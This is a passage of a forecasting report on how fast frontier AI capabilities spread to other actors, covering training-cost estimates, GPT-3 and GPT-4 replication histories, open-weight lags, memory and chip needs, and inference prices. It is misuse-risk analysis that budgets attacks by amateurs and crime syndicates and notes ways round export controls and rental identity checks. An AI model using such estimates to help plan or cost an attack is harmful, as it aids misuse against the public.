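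*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three of the lower estimates, all around three- or fourfold a year. One is an Epoch AI estimate for training, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the prices people pay to use models. The similarity between the figures for training and use is not confirmation of either, because the two costs can change at different rates.

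It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress might come from better training data. If so, an outsider who reads about a new method may gain little without similar data, but may gain a lot by collecting the outputs of a strong model.

### What the estimates mean for dates

Forecasters also need to account for cheaper chips to turn these estimates into costs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that price performance improves about 1.3-fold a year, slightly slower than Scharre assumed. The table applies that rate to a training run that initially costs $100 million.

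| Estimate | Algorithms, per year | With cheaper chips | Wait until $1 million | Wait until $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3-fold | 3.9-fold | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold | 7.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | 10-fold | 13-fold | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
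| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 21-fold | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 78-fold | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

The disagreement matters most among the slower rates. Moving from 3-fold to 6-fold brings the $1 million date forward by 14 months, while the much larger jump from 16-fold to 60-fold brings it forward by less than six. The full range of Epoch AI's main estimate, 1 to 50, is too wide to plan with because it allows anything from 13 months to more than 17 years.

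The right row also depends on the actor. For a company that can train on the outputs of stronger models, hire experienced staff and use good public data, the cost of catching up may well fall 10-fold a year or more. Threefold is a better guess for a group that has to work from published pre-training methods. A forecast should not apply the fastest rates for many years. At 16-fold a year for algorithms, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen from $50 million in 2022 to a few hundred dollars by 2026, which is hard to believe.

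### The missing cost of running a model

Pilz and colleagues point out that algorithmic efficiency affects the cost of running a model as well as the cost of training it, but their equations cover only the training cost.

The omission matters more now than it did in 2023. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so a developer can get better results by using more computation on each answer. A small model may then match a larger one that took far more computation to train, though the small model would cost more to run.

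*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* gives the example of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with roughly a tenth of the training computation, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost a similar amount per token (a fragment of text) and needed many more tokens to reach an answer.

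The MIRI researcher does not consider this a serious problem for forecasts of catastrophic misuse, because running costs are usually small next to the budgets of dangerous actors. The researcher cites an experiment in which each successful use of a language model to exploit a software flaw cost about $24. The sceptical reader replies that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks a model can manage, which is where a new danger would first appear.

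For an actor who spends $1 million training a model, using it will often add little to the total cost. The cost of use matters much more to someone who downloads or steals the weights, because they pay nothing for training.

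## GPT-3 and GPT-4 ability: two completed histories

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and anyone can now download a model about as capable as either. Their histories therefore show when each barrier fell. Neither model was especially dangerous, but other actors matched their general abilities by routes that would also work for a dangerous model.

### Who matched GPT-3

The fullest account of GPT-3's spread is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier wrote in 2022. Cottier looked for models similar in design to GPT-3 that took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. Many of the figures are rough estimates, but the main dates are fairly clear.

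| Date | Model and developer | Months after GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Gopher, DeepMind | 7 | Nobody outside the company |
| June 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo, AI21 Labs | About 12 | Nobody outside the company |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B, Meta | 23 | Researchers Meta approved |
| July 2022 | BLOOM, BigScience | 26 | Anyone |

DeepMind was the first to train a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, but did not publish it until late 2021. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held the paper back for nine months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Anyone relying on announcements would have dated the first model to match GPT-3 to mid-2021, several months too late.

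After OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind took seven months to build something like it and Google took about 18. Both already had the money, chips and engineers, so the formula for waiting times would give them no wait. Cottier thinks the delay came from not realising how useful such a model would be. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up its spread. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had kept its results secret, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover them, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

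For everyone else, the main obstacle was computing power, followed by skilled staff. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind had come from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. No university, very small company or government laboratory had built such a model alone.

### What a copy of GPT-3 cost

Meta deliberately set out to reproduce GPT-3, so its project gives an unusually direct comparison of costs.

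| | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The $12 million estimate has a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. It is well above Pilz and colleagues' minimum of $4.6 million.

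The price of the final run fell sevenfold in two years, or about 2.7-fold a year, mostly because of better chips. Meta trained on Nvidia's A100, which cost about as much to rent as the V100 that OpenAI used but can be up to six times as efficient. Meta gained little from better training methods because it was copying an existing design. In March 2022 DeepMind published a method that trains a smaller model on more text. Cottier calculated that this method would cut the computation for a model of GPT-3's quality by another two-thirds and bring the price of the final run to just under $1 million on rented processors.

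A project with $1 million could not necessarily have built such a model, because less experienced teams waste more computing on failed attempts. Cottier estimated that a group with $2 million for computing would have needed the talent and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. Going by cost alone, Cottier expected about 100 more organisations to build one by August 2024, but cut that to 20 to allow for the shortage of skilled people.

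Some groups also got more computing than they could pay for. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, spent almost none of its own money on GPT-NeoX-20B, a model somewhat weaker than GPT-3, because a cloud company donated the processors. French state agencies gave BigScience computing time worth more than $3 million for BLOOM. A forecast based only on each actor's own budget would not have predicted either model.

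### Downloading and running it

Meta let researchers apply for OPT-175B's weights, and Cottier thought hundreds to thousands of them could get access. BLOOM, released two months later, did not require approval. Even so, Cottier was 90% confident in November 2022 that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3.

Running BLOOM was cheap compared with training it. Renting enough processors to run it for a day cost about $240, and the model could produce 150 million English words in that time. The same amount of text from OpenAI's paid service would have cost $4,000. But customers of the service needed almost no skill, while someone running BLOOM on their own needed roughly the ability of a top computer science graduate with three months to spend on it.

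Cottier estimated that a year of automated posting, equal in volume to 1% of all tweets, would have cost about $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for staff. The largest use that seemed practical would have cost $2.6 million in computing, about a fifth of the cost of developing the model (90% range: 10% to 68%).

Cottier concluded that governments and laboratories should concentrate on the development stage, where the barriers are higher. This approach works only as long as every developer withholds its model's weights. After July 2022, a criminal group that wanted GPT-3's ability could skip development and pay only to run a model, which is cheaper.

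### GPT-4

GPT-4's training run used more than 10^25 FLOP, at least 30 times as much as GPT-3's, and cost about $50 million by Scharre's estimate.

When others caught up depends on the test. Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis of consumer hardware lists scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions, and ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The earliest version of GPT-4 in the data, from June 2023, scored 31% on GPQA Diamond and had an LMArena rating of 1,275.

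| Date | Milestone | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First rival on GPQA: Anthropic's Claude 2, with 35% | 4 |
| February 2024 | First rival on LMArena: Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, rated 1,322 | 11 |
| April 2024 at the latest | First open-weight match on GPQA | 13 at most |
| April 2024 | First match on one consumer card on GPQA: Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, with 33% | 13 |
| June 2024 | First match on one consumer card on LMArena: Google's Gemma 2 27B, rated 1,286 | 15 |
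| March 2025 | Price per token at equal performance more than 10-fold lower than in April 2023 | 24 |

Phi 3 Medium is itself an open-weight model, so the first open-weight match came no later than April 2024, but a larger model may have reached that level sooner. The price is from Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which compares models of equivalent performance in general, not just at GPT-4's level.

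Models that run on a consumer graphics card probably didn't truly match GPT-4 as early as April 2024. Random guessing scores about 25% on GPQA, so 33% against 31% is a small difference between two weak results. On LMArena, Phi 3 Medium was 74 points behind. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. June is a safer date for the match, because Gemma 2 27B beat GPT-4 on both measures.

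### How GPT-4's ability fitted on one card

Epoch AI estimated the largest model that would fit in a graphics card's memory by assuming that users compress the weights to about four bits each, or 0.54 bytes per weight including overhead. The card must also store intermediate results for the text the model is working on, which take about 6.6 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens, and the supporting software takes another two gigabytes. That leaves room for about 27 billion weights on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and about 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes and cost under $2,500.

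The data list GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. At the same compression as Gemma 2 27B, which just fits on one RTX 4090, GPT-4's weights alone would fill about 970 gigabytes, the memory of some 40 of those cards. The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, five months before OpenAI released GPT-4. People who already owned one got GPT-4's ability because developers had built a much smaller model that could match it. A forecast of the chip requirement based only on how fast consumer hardware improves would have been badly wrong.

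GPT-3 had been following the same trend. OPT-175B's weights would take up about 95 gigabytes at this compression, but Cottier calculated that a model trained with DeepMind's method would need only about 15 billion weights to match GPT-3. These would take up eight gigabytes.

Across all the models it studied, Epoch AI found that the best ones that run on a single graphics card trailed the frontier by an average of 6.3 to 12.4 months, depending on the test. The lag was longest on LMArena, the test that developers of small models would find hardest to prepare for with practice questions. The small models were also catching up on LMArena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

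These lags apply to fairly short tasks. The memory a model needs for its intermediate results grows with the length of the text, and reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length the intermediate results take up 15 gigabytes instead of 6.6, so the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold shrinks from about 40 billion weights to about 25 billion. Someone planning a long cyber operation would therefore wait longer for a model that fits on one card than someone who wants exam questions answered.

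### Prices per token and costs per task

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper to use range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year. They differ mostly because researchers hold different things constant.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of a given model fell by only about 7% a year, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu's main estimate is that capability-adjusted prices fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

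Other researchers track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Zhu cites a 2025 Epoch AI analysis that Cottier co-wrote, which found that the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score.

Token prices don't reflect the extra tokens that newer models often use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) looked instead at the cost of running whole benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. But they point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more costly models.

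The two findings are compatible. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost per task has risen because leading models now complete longer tasks. On the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, these models cost about 3% as much as a human doing the same work, and that share has not increased.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about running costs. He argues that reinforcement learning, one method of improving models, is approaching its limits, so further progress will depend on using more computation for every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that users pay for those steps each time, but argues that the cost of any fixed capability then falls quickly. If so, a new dangerous capability could be expensive to use when it first appears and cheap a year or two later.

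How quickly costs have fallen since 2025 is less clear. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, that figure is based on the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across different models, reasoning settings and token limits. Prices fell much more slowly in Zhu's own data. Even the lowest price per token among models in the top quarter of capability as of January 2025 fell by about 57% a year, or 2.3-fold.

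Part of the gap comes from which models each researcher counts. For 56 models used through one online marketplace in 2025, Zhu found a sevenfold fall per year after adjusting for capability, and about a 21-fold fall after giving more weight to popular models. The measured rate also depends on the period. February and September 2025 account for half of the total fall in Zhu's main index, and new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano caused much of it. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

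Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. One estimate has it rising 36% a year from April 2025, another has it more than doubling each year from September 2025, and a third has it falling 38% a year from March 2026. None is precise enough to establish whether the price rose or fell. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task finding that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The data also cover just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they cannot confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

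### The measure a misuse timeline needs

An attacker wants to complete a particular task and does not care what a token costs or which model is used, so the most useful measure is the least money needed to complete it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a version of this for benchmarks as the least that must be spent on a model for it to reach a fixed score. If the model can never reach the score, no finite amount is enough.

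For a misuse timeline, the forecaster would choose a required probability of completing the harmful task, then find the cheapest model available to the actor that meets it. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for fixed performance and Epoch AI's 13-fold figure come closest to this approach. The rising cost of running the best models is relevant instead to how much the next capability will cost when it first appears.

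To see how much the choice matters, suppose that a task costs $10,000 when an AI system first completes it and that an individual can spend $100. For the two token-based measures, the table assumes that the task always takes the same number of tokens.

| Measure | Yearly fall | Wait until the task costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token of one model (Zhu) | 7% | 66 years |
| Price per token at constant capability (Zhu) | 40% | 9 years |
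| Cost of a fixed benchmark score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Cheapest way to reach fixed performance (Epoch AI) | 13-fold | 1.8 years |

Measuring by the price of one model would make the individual seem harmless for a lifetime. Measures based on a low-cost way to reach a fixed level of performance differ from one another by only about a year.

Posted prices are still an imperfect guide, because they apply only to people a provider accepts as customers. Zhu notes that subsidies and strategic pricing may also put prices far from the real cost. Someone running downloaded weights pays for rented processors, or for a graphics card and electricity. In 2022, running BLOOM this way was about 17 times cheaper per word than using OpenAI's service, provided the user had enough work to keep the processors busy all day.

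Redwood Research's comparison with human labour suggests that operating cost often won't delay a well-funded group much. If the 3% figure holds for harmful tasks, work that would take $10,000 of an expert's time will cost about $300 once a model can do it with a 50% success rate. Cost matters more to individuals and to groups that need thousands of attempts.

### The order in which the barriers fell

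Both abilities spread in broadly the same order. OpenAI sold access to each model before anyone else is known to have matched it, so paying customers were the first outsiders to use the ability. Next, a rich rival trained an equivalent model. Then a developer released weights that anyone could download. Models small enough to run on one graphics card appeared at about the same time as those weights or later.

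Individuals got both GPT-3 and GPT-4 ability before most of them could afford to train such a model, because a company or a publicly funded project paid for the training and gave away the result. When Meta released OPT-175B, copying GPT-3 still cost $6 million, including experiments. Scharre projected that matching GPT-4 in 2024 would cost $4 million, and even if the true cost was several times lower, few individuals could have paid it.

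The later steps were much closer together for GPT-4. The gap between the first rival and the first weights open to anyone was 19 months for GPT-3 but at most nine months for GPT-4, as measured on GPQA. BLOOM's users needed several processors, whereas by June 2024 people could download a model that matched GPT-4 and run it on a gaming graphics card. A forecaster who relied on GPT-3's history and treated downloading and running as two separate delays would have overestimated how much time defenders had.

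Cottier had expected the next leading models to be at least as hard to reproduce as GPT-3 because they would need more computing power. GPT-4 needed far more, and OpenAI kept its methods secret, yet a downloadable model matched it in about half the time it took to match GPT-3. Epoch AI credits distillation, better graphics cards, and open-weight developers who increased their computing power about as fast as the leaders. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, since Cottier judged models on their overall performance and the earliest GPT-4 dates depend on a single test. But even with the later date of June 2024, matching GPT-4 took 15 months, compared with 26 months for GPT-3.

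Both histories leave out theft. Cottier did not study leaks or espionage, which seemed to have played no part in GPT-3's spread, and nobody is publicly known to have stolen GPT-4's weights. A thief could have obtained either model before an open-weight model first matched it, but would have needed enough memory to run the original. For GPT-4 that would have meant dozens of gaming cards or the equivalent in a data centre, so needing so many chips would at first have kept out individuals but not states or large companies.

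## Open-weight models: how far behind, and what they take to run

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only the operating barrier and the chip requirement remain, and the best open-weight models need a lot of chips. Amazon's Ergo, published on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, published four weeks earlier by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, more than GPT-4 reportedly had. A timeline for this route therefore has to include both the lag before an open-weight model matches a closed one and the further wait until a given actor can run it.

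### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. Its researchers combine many tests into one index. For each day, they take the best open-weight model available and find the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This counts a statistical tie as catching up, and the lag would be six months if the open-weight model needed a strictly higher score. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

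Ties matter when measuring how far open-weight models lag, because the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Both scores could be off by several points, so the two models may be equally capable.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag at release by counting the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Ergo was 175. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

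By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by one day each day until a better one is released. Epoch AI's average includes these waiting periods, but Raschka's figures measure the lag only on release days.

A release-day lag also applies only to the highest level the new model reaches. Suppose closed models first score 60 in January and 70 in May, and the best open-weight model jumps from 55 to 70 in July. The lag is two months at a score of 70 but six months at 60, so if a dangerous capability appears at 60, defenders had six months before it reached open-weight models.

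*How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (Ihle and colleagues, 2026) measures these levels separately on 17 tests. The lag is the time from when a closed model first passes a certain score to when an open-weight model does. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. It was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

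The difference probably arises because open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests. But the figure from the private tests could be too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Closed developers have also had some exposure to two of the private tests, which may have helped their models pass each level early.

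The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how much the measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, higher than every closed model in the comparison. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, it scored 13.1%, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. Amazon had an interest in making Ergo look good on its own tasks, but it had less of an obvious reason to exaggerate the gap between two competitors.

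Open-weight models can have a short lag and still be far from the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but it scored 51 on the index, while the best closed model scored 60.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Daily average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without ties |
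| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on release, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on release, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Ergo on release, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Ihle and colleagues | Levels passed on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Ihle and colleagues | Levels passed on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

For a misuse timeline, the private tests are probably the better guide to the typical lag, because developers are unlikely to have trained for an attacker's exact task. A cautious planner should still allow for a lag of only two months. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months for cyber capability.

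### Trend lines that reach zero

In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a straight line to open-weight models' lag on one popular index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line projected that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, was half joking, and then repeated the analysis on 18 measures. The average lag had barely changed, at just under five months. In programming, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other measures it had grown somewhat.

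On December 3, Raschka put the lag at 93 days. He used a different index from the same company, so the comparison with the forecast is inexact, but the gap had clearly not closed. Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

A straight line is a poor model of this lag because it can fall to zero and below. Developers who learn from a leader's model need time to study it, train their own and publish the result. As they get faster, those steps make up more of the remaining delay. The lag could still reach zero if an open-weight developer took the lead through its own research, but faster imitation in the past is weak evidence that this will happen.

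In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a single trend and divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic models, which carry out long tasks with software tools. In each era, a closed developer jumps ahead and others then work out how it did so. They find that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each new era.

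Three eras give only two halvings, and the choice of models and tests depended partly on judgement. The finding is compatible with Dborin's flat average, because open-weight developers may match the first model of an era sooner while the leaders keep releasing better ones. The halving matters most for a danger that arrives with a new kind of model, because a preparation window based on the previous era would then be too long.

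### What shortens or lengthens the lag

Distillation shortens the lag by giving a developer examples that would be expensive to produce from scratch. The developer sends a stronger model many problems, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A model that learns by trial and error may fail many times before it solves a hard problem, but a model trained on working solutions can skip most of those failures.

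To distill a stronger model, a developer first has to collect answers from it. If a laboratory keeps the model private or offers it only to trusted customers, imitators have fewer answers to learn from. The distilled model may also be weak in areas the developer's questions did not cover.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored close to Western frontier models on popular tests but was far behind in cyber capability and mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that both gaps could point to distillation. They don't prove it, because a company that concentrated on programming and office work might produce a model with the same gaps without copying anyone.

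Moonshot also does substantial training of its own. It built K3.1 Pro by putting K3 through large-scale reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). K3.1 Pro's release-day lag was a third shorter than K3's. Improving an existing model this way can be much faster than training a new one.

The lag also depends on whether companies want to publish their models. Amazon's Ron Diamant told The Korea Times (*Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*, 2026) that there was "a miss in the market" because no American company of Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model. Other companies hold back some of their best models. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI's data list the larger Qwen3-Max as available only through a paid service.

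Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4, so 12 of the 64 days came from its release schedule. If it had never published them, the lag on December 3 could have been as long as 177 days, Ergo's figure. One company's decision can therefore change the lag by almost three months.

Developers can also withhold a particular ability when they publish a model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse. On one internal test, the published model solved 81% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The reduction is modest, and someone with the weights could try to train the ability back in.

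Epoch AI and Raschka count the lag from the release date, so they underestimate it when closed developers delay a release. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had paused its next model. A pause like that lets open-weight models get closer to the public frontier, but they don't reach a given capability any sooner, and may reach it later because there is no new model to learn from.

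### How much memory the weights fill

Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights take up 550 gigabytes when compressed to four bits (half a byte) each. In theory, that fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, or on 18 32-gigabyte consumer graphics cards.

Real files are larger, because the compression needs some extra numbers and developers leave parts of the model uncompressed. Lambda, which rents out AI chips, lists a four-bit file of about 330 gigabytes for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The model has 550 billion weights, so that is 0.6 bytes per weight. The table shows how much difference this makes, excluding memory for the text the model is working on.

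| Model | Weights | At 0.5 bytes each | At 0.6 bytes each | 80 GB chips | 32 GB cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 275 GB | 330 GB | 4 to 5 | 9 to 11 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 660 GB | 7 to 9 | 18 to 21 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | 18 to 21 | 44 to 53 |

At 0.6 bytes per weight, Ergo would not fit on the eight-chip server. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives the published minimum as four of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which have about 1,150 gigabytes of memory in total. Nvidia recommends the same number for each working copy of another model, Inkling, whose file is about 592 gigabytes. The spare memory holds the software and intermediate results.

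Amazon recommends the compressed version of Ergo by default, so users do not have to compress the model themselves and risk damaging it. The full-precision version needs 16 chips.

Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights, or 5%, for each token. Each layer contains 256 groups of weights called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token, plus one that it always uses. This design, known as a mixture of experts, makes the model much cheaper to run. But the next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory, and the design doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to hold them.

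### Speed, price and number of copies

A user who is willing to wait can run the model on slower memory. To produce one token, the hardware has to read the 55 billion weights in use, or about 28 gigabytes. An RTX 5090 gaming card reads about 1.8 terabytes a second, so a row of these cards, each holding some of the layers and working in turn, could produce at most about 65 tokens a second for one task. An ordinary server that keeps the weights in its main memory might read 0.5 terabytes a second, which allows at most about 18 tokens a second, while Amazon's own chips produce more than 400.

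Amazon reports that Ergo takes an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 to attempt a software engineering task. If Ergo spends all of that time generating text at 400 tokens a second, the gaming cards would need about an hour and a half to generate the same amount, and the ordinary server more than five hours. A patient individual could accept either wait, but someone racing to exploit a software flaw before its owner fixes it might not.

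Ergo succeeded on 65.4% of those tasks, so each success cost about $2.16. A thousand attempts would cost $1,410 and take ten days if run one after another, or one day if run ten at a time. Simultaneous attempts can share a copy of the weights because the chips can read a weight once and apply it to several tasks, but each task needs its own working memory.

Much larger campaigns need more copies of the model. Making 100,000 attempts in a day means running about 1,000 at a time. Assuming one server could handle 20 at once, the campaign would need 50 servers. The number of chips needed for one attempt is therefore a poor guide to who can attack on a large scale.

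Almost anyone can afford to run a single copy on rented hardware. Spheron AI's *fuse-1-Lite GPU Requirements*, a seller's page, lists an RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes of memory at about $0.72 an hour. Thirty of them would provide 720 gigabytes for about $22 an hour, but would be slow without fast connections between them. The comparison below assumes $30 an hour for a proper server with enough memory.

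| Budget | Time on a rented server | Attempts at Amazon's reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (amateur) | 33 hours | About 700 |
| $10,000 (lone professional) | Two weeks | About 7,000 |
| $1 million (crime syndicate) | Almost four years | About 700,000 |

Buying the cards is harder. If the software takes two gigabytes on each card, Ergo would need at least 22 cards with 32 gigabytes each. At just under $2,500 each, they would cost about $55,000, plus the computers to put them in. A crime syndicate could easily pay that, but a lone professional with $10,000 could not.

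Running the model on private hardware is not necessarily cheaper. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* gives Amazon's price as $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. To match the output price alone, a $30-an-hour server would have to produce about 2,800 tokens a second, which means running many tasks at once. Someone who rents the server for a single task pays more than Amazon's price in exchange for privacy and control.

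### How soon it could fit on one card

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly developers fit a fixed ability into fewer weights. They compare the number of weights in a model with the number that a standard reference model would need to perform equally well. By this measure, the ability that the best open-weight models get from each weight doubled about every 3.5 months. If that continues, a model that shrinks from N₀ weights to N₁ with the same ability takes

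t = 3.5 × log₂(N₀/N₁) months.

A model with Ergo's ability would have to shrink about 17-fold, from 550 gigabytes to 32, to fit on a single gaming card. That would take 14 months, until early 2028. But the card also needs room for working memory, which by Epoch AI's estimates leaves space for only about 40 billion weights on short tasks and 25 billion on long ones.

| Model to match | For short tasks on one card | For long reasoning on one card |
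|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 17 months | 19 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 21 months | 24 months |

These waits could be overestimates. A model that uses all its weights for every token can often match a mixture of experts with a larger total. One rough rule estimates the equivalent size as the square root of the total weights times the weights in use, which gives about 250 billion for Ergo. Starting from that size, the wait for short tasks is only nine months. Epoch AI found that frontier ability reaches a single card within a year. Ergo matched a closed model from June 2026, so that finding suggests an even earlier date, about June 2027. The size of model needed to match GPT-4 also fell faster than the densing law implies, halving about every two and a half months if GPT-4's reported size is right.

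These estimated waits could also be too short. Xiao and colleagues rely on benchmark scores, which can overstate what small models can do. A small model can learn to reason well but has less room to store facts, so an ability that depends on a lot of specialist knowledge may be harder to fit into one. The 3.5-month doubling may also not continue. If it slowed to seven months, Ergo's 14 months would become 28.

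A forecaster should therefore treat 14 months as the middle of a wide range, from about six months to well over two years. The delay applies only to people who will only use one card, since anyone willing to rent a server can use the original model immediately.

### When answers need more computation

Toby Ord argues that published or stolen weights become less valuable as models use more computation to answer each question. If a model performs well only when it can work through each problem at length, someone who has the weights but few chips cannot get the full benefit, and the advantage stays with whoever has large data centres. On this view, open-weight models pose less risk in the wrong hands but also bring fewer benefits to everyone else.

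If a harmful task needed 100 times as much computation as one of Amazon's software tasks, one attempt would cost $141 and take about 24 hours at Ergo's rates. That would do little to stop a criminal group that needed one success, but a group that needed thousands of successes, or a success within an hour, would need far more chips.

The effect depends on how the extra computation is used. A longer chain of reasoning mainly takes more time, and it can run on the chips that already hold the weights if they have enough memory for the intermediate results. Running hundreds of separate attempts and choosing the best takes more chips or more time. Ord's argument is therefore stronger for fast or large campaigns than for a single slow attempt.

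Extra computation can even lower the chip requirement, since a user with little memory can sometimes run a smaller model for longer. Ord's argument therefore supports the claim that the barrier to running a capability is higher when it first appears, but it does not show that individuals will have to wait longer for hardware.

### Export controls and rented chips

Export controls affect this route mostly before the weights are published. Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models, and training such models takes large numbers of chips. If controls slow that training, the lag grows for everyone who would have downloaded the models, in any country. The effect shrinks if companies elsewhere publish models of similar quality, as Amazon is now trying to do.

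Once a model's weights are published, export controls on chips are a much weaker barrier to running one copy. Four to nine chips are enough for Ergo's weights, and it is hard to stop so few from crossing a border. Older chips can also work. Lambda's instructions for Nemotron 3 Ultra include a server of eight H100s, which can store four-bit weights but do the arithmetic at higher precision. A restricted state would have much more trouble assembling the thousands of chips needed for a very large campaign.

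Rental weakens the controls further, because a rule against exporting a chip does not by itself stop someone abroad from renting it over the internet. A government can require rental companies to check their customers' identities, but the checks work only if most companies carry them out, and a criminal can use a front company or a stolen account to get around them.

The rental company also sees less than a model developer would. If a customer runs downloaded weights on a rented server, the company may see only that its chips are busy. Even when Amazon hosts Ergo itself, it does not store prompts or outputs and its operators have no access to the machines, according to Business Standard. Businesses want that privacy for their data, but it would also leave investigators with few records of what an attacker asked the model to do.

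## Claude Mythos and cyber attack ability since April 2026

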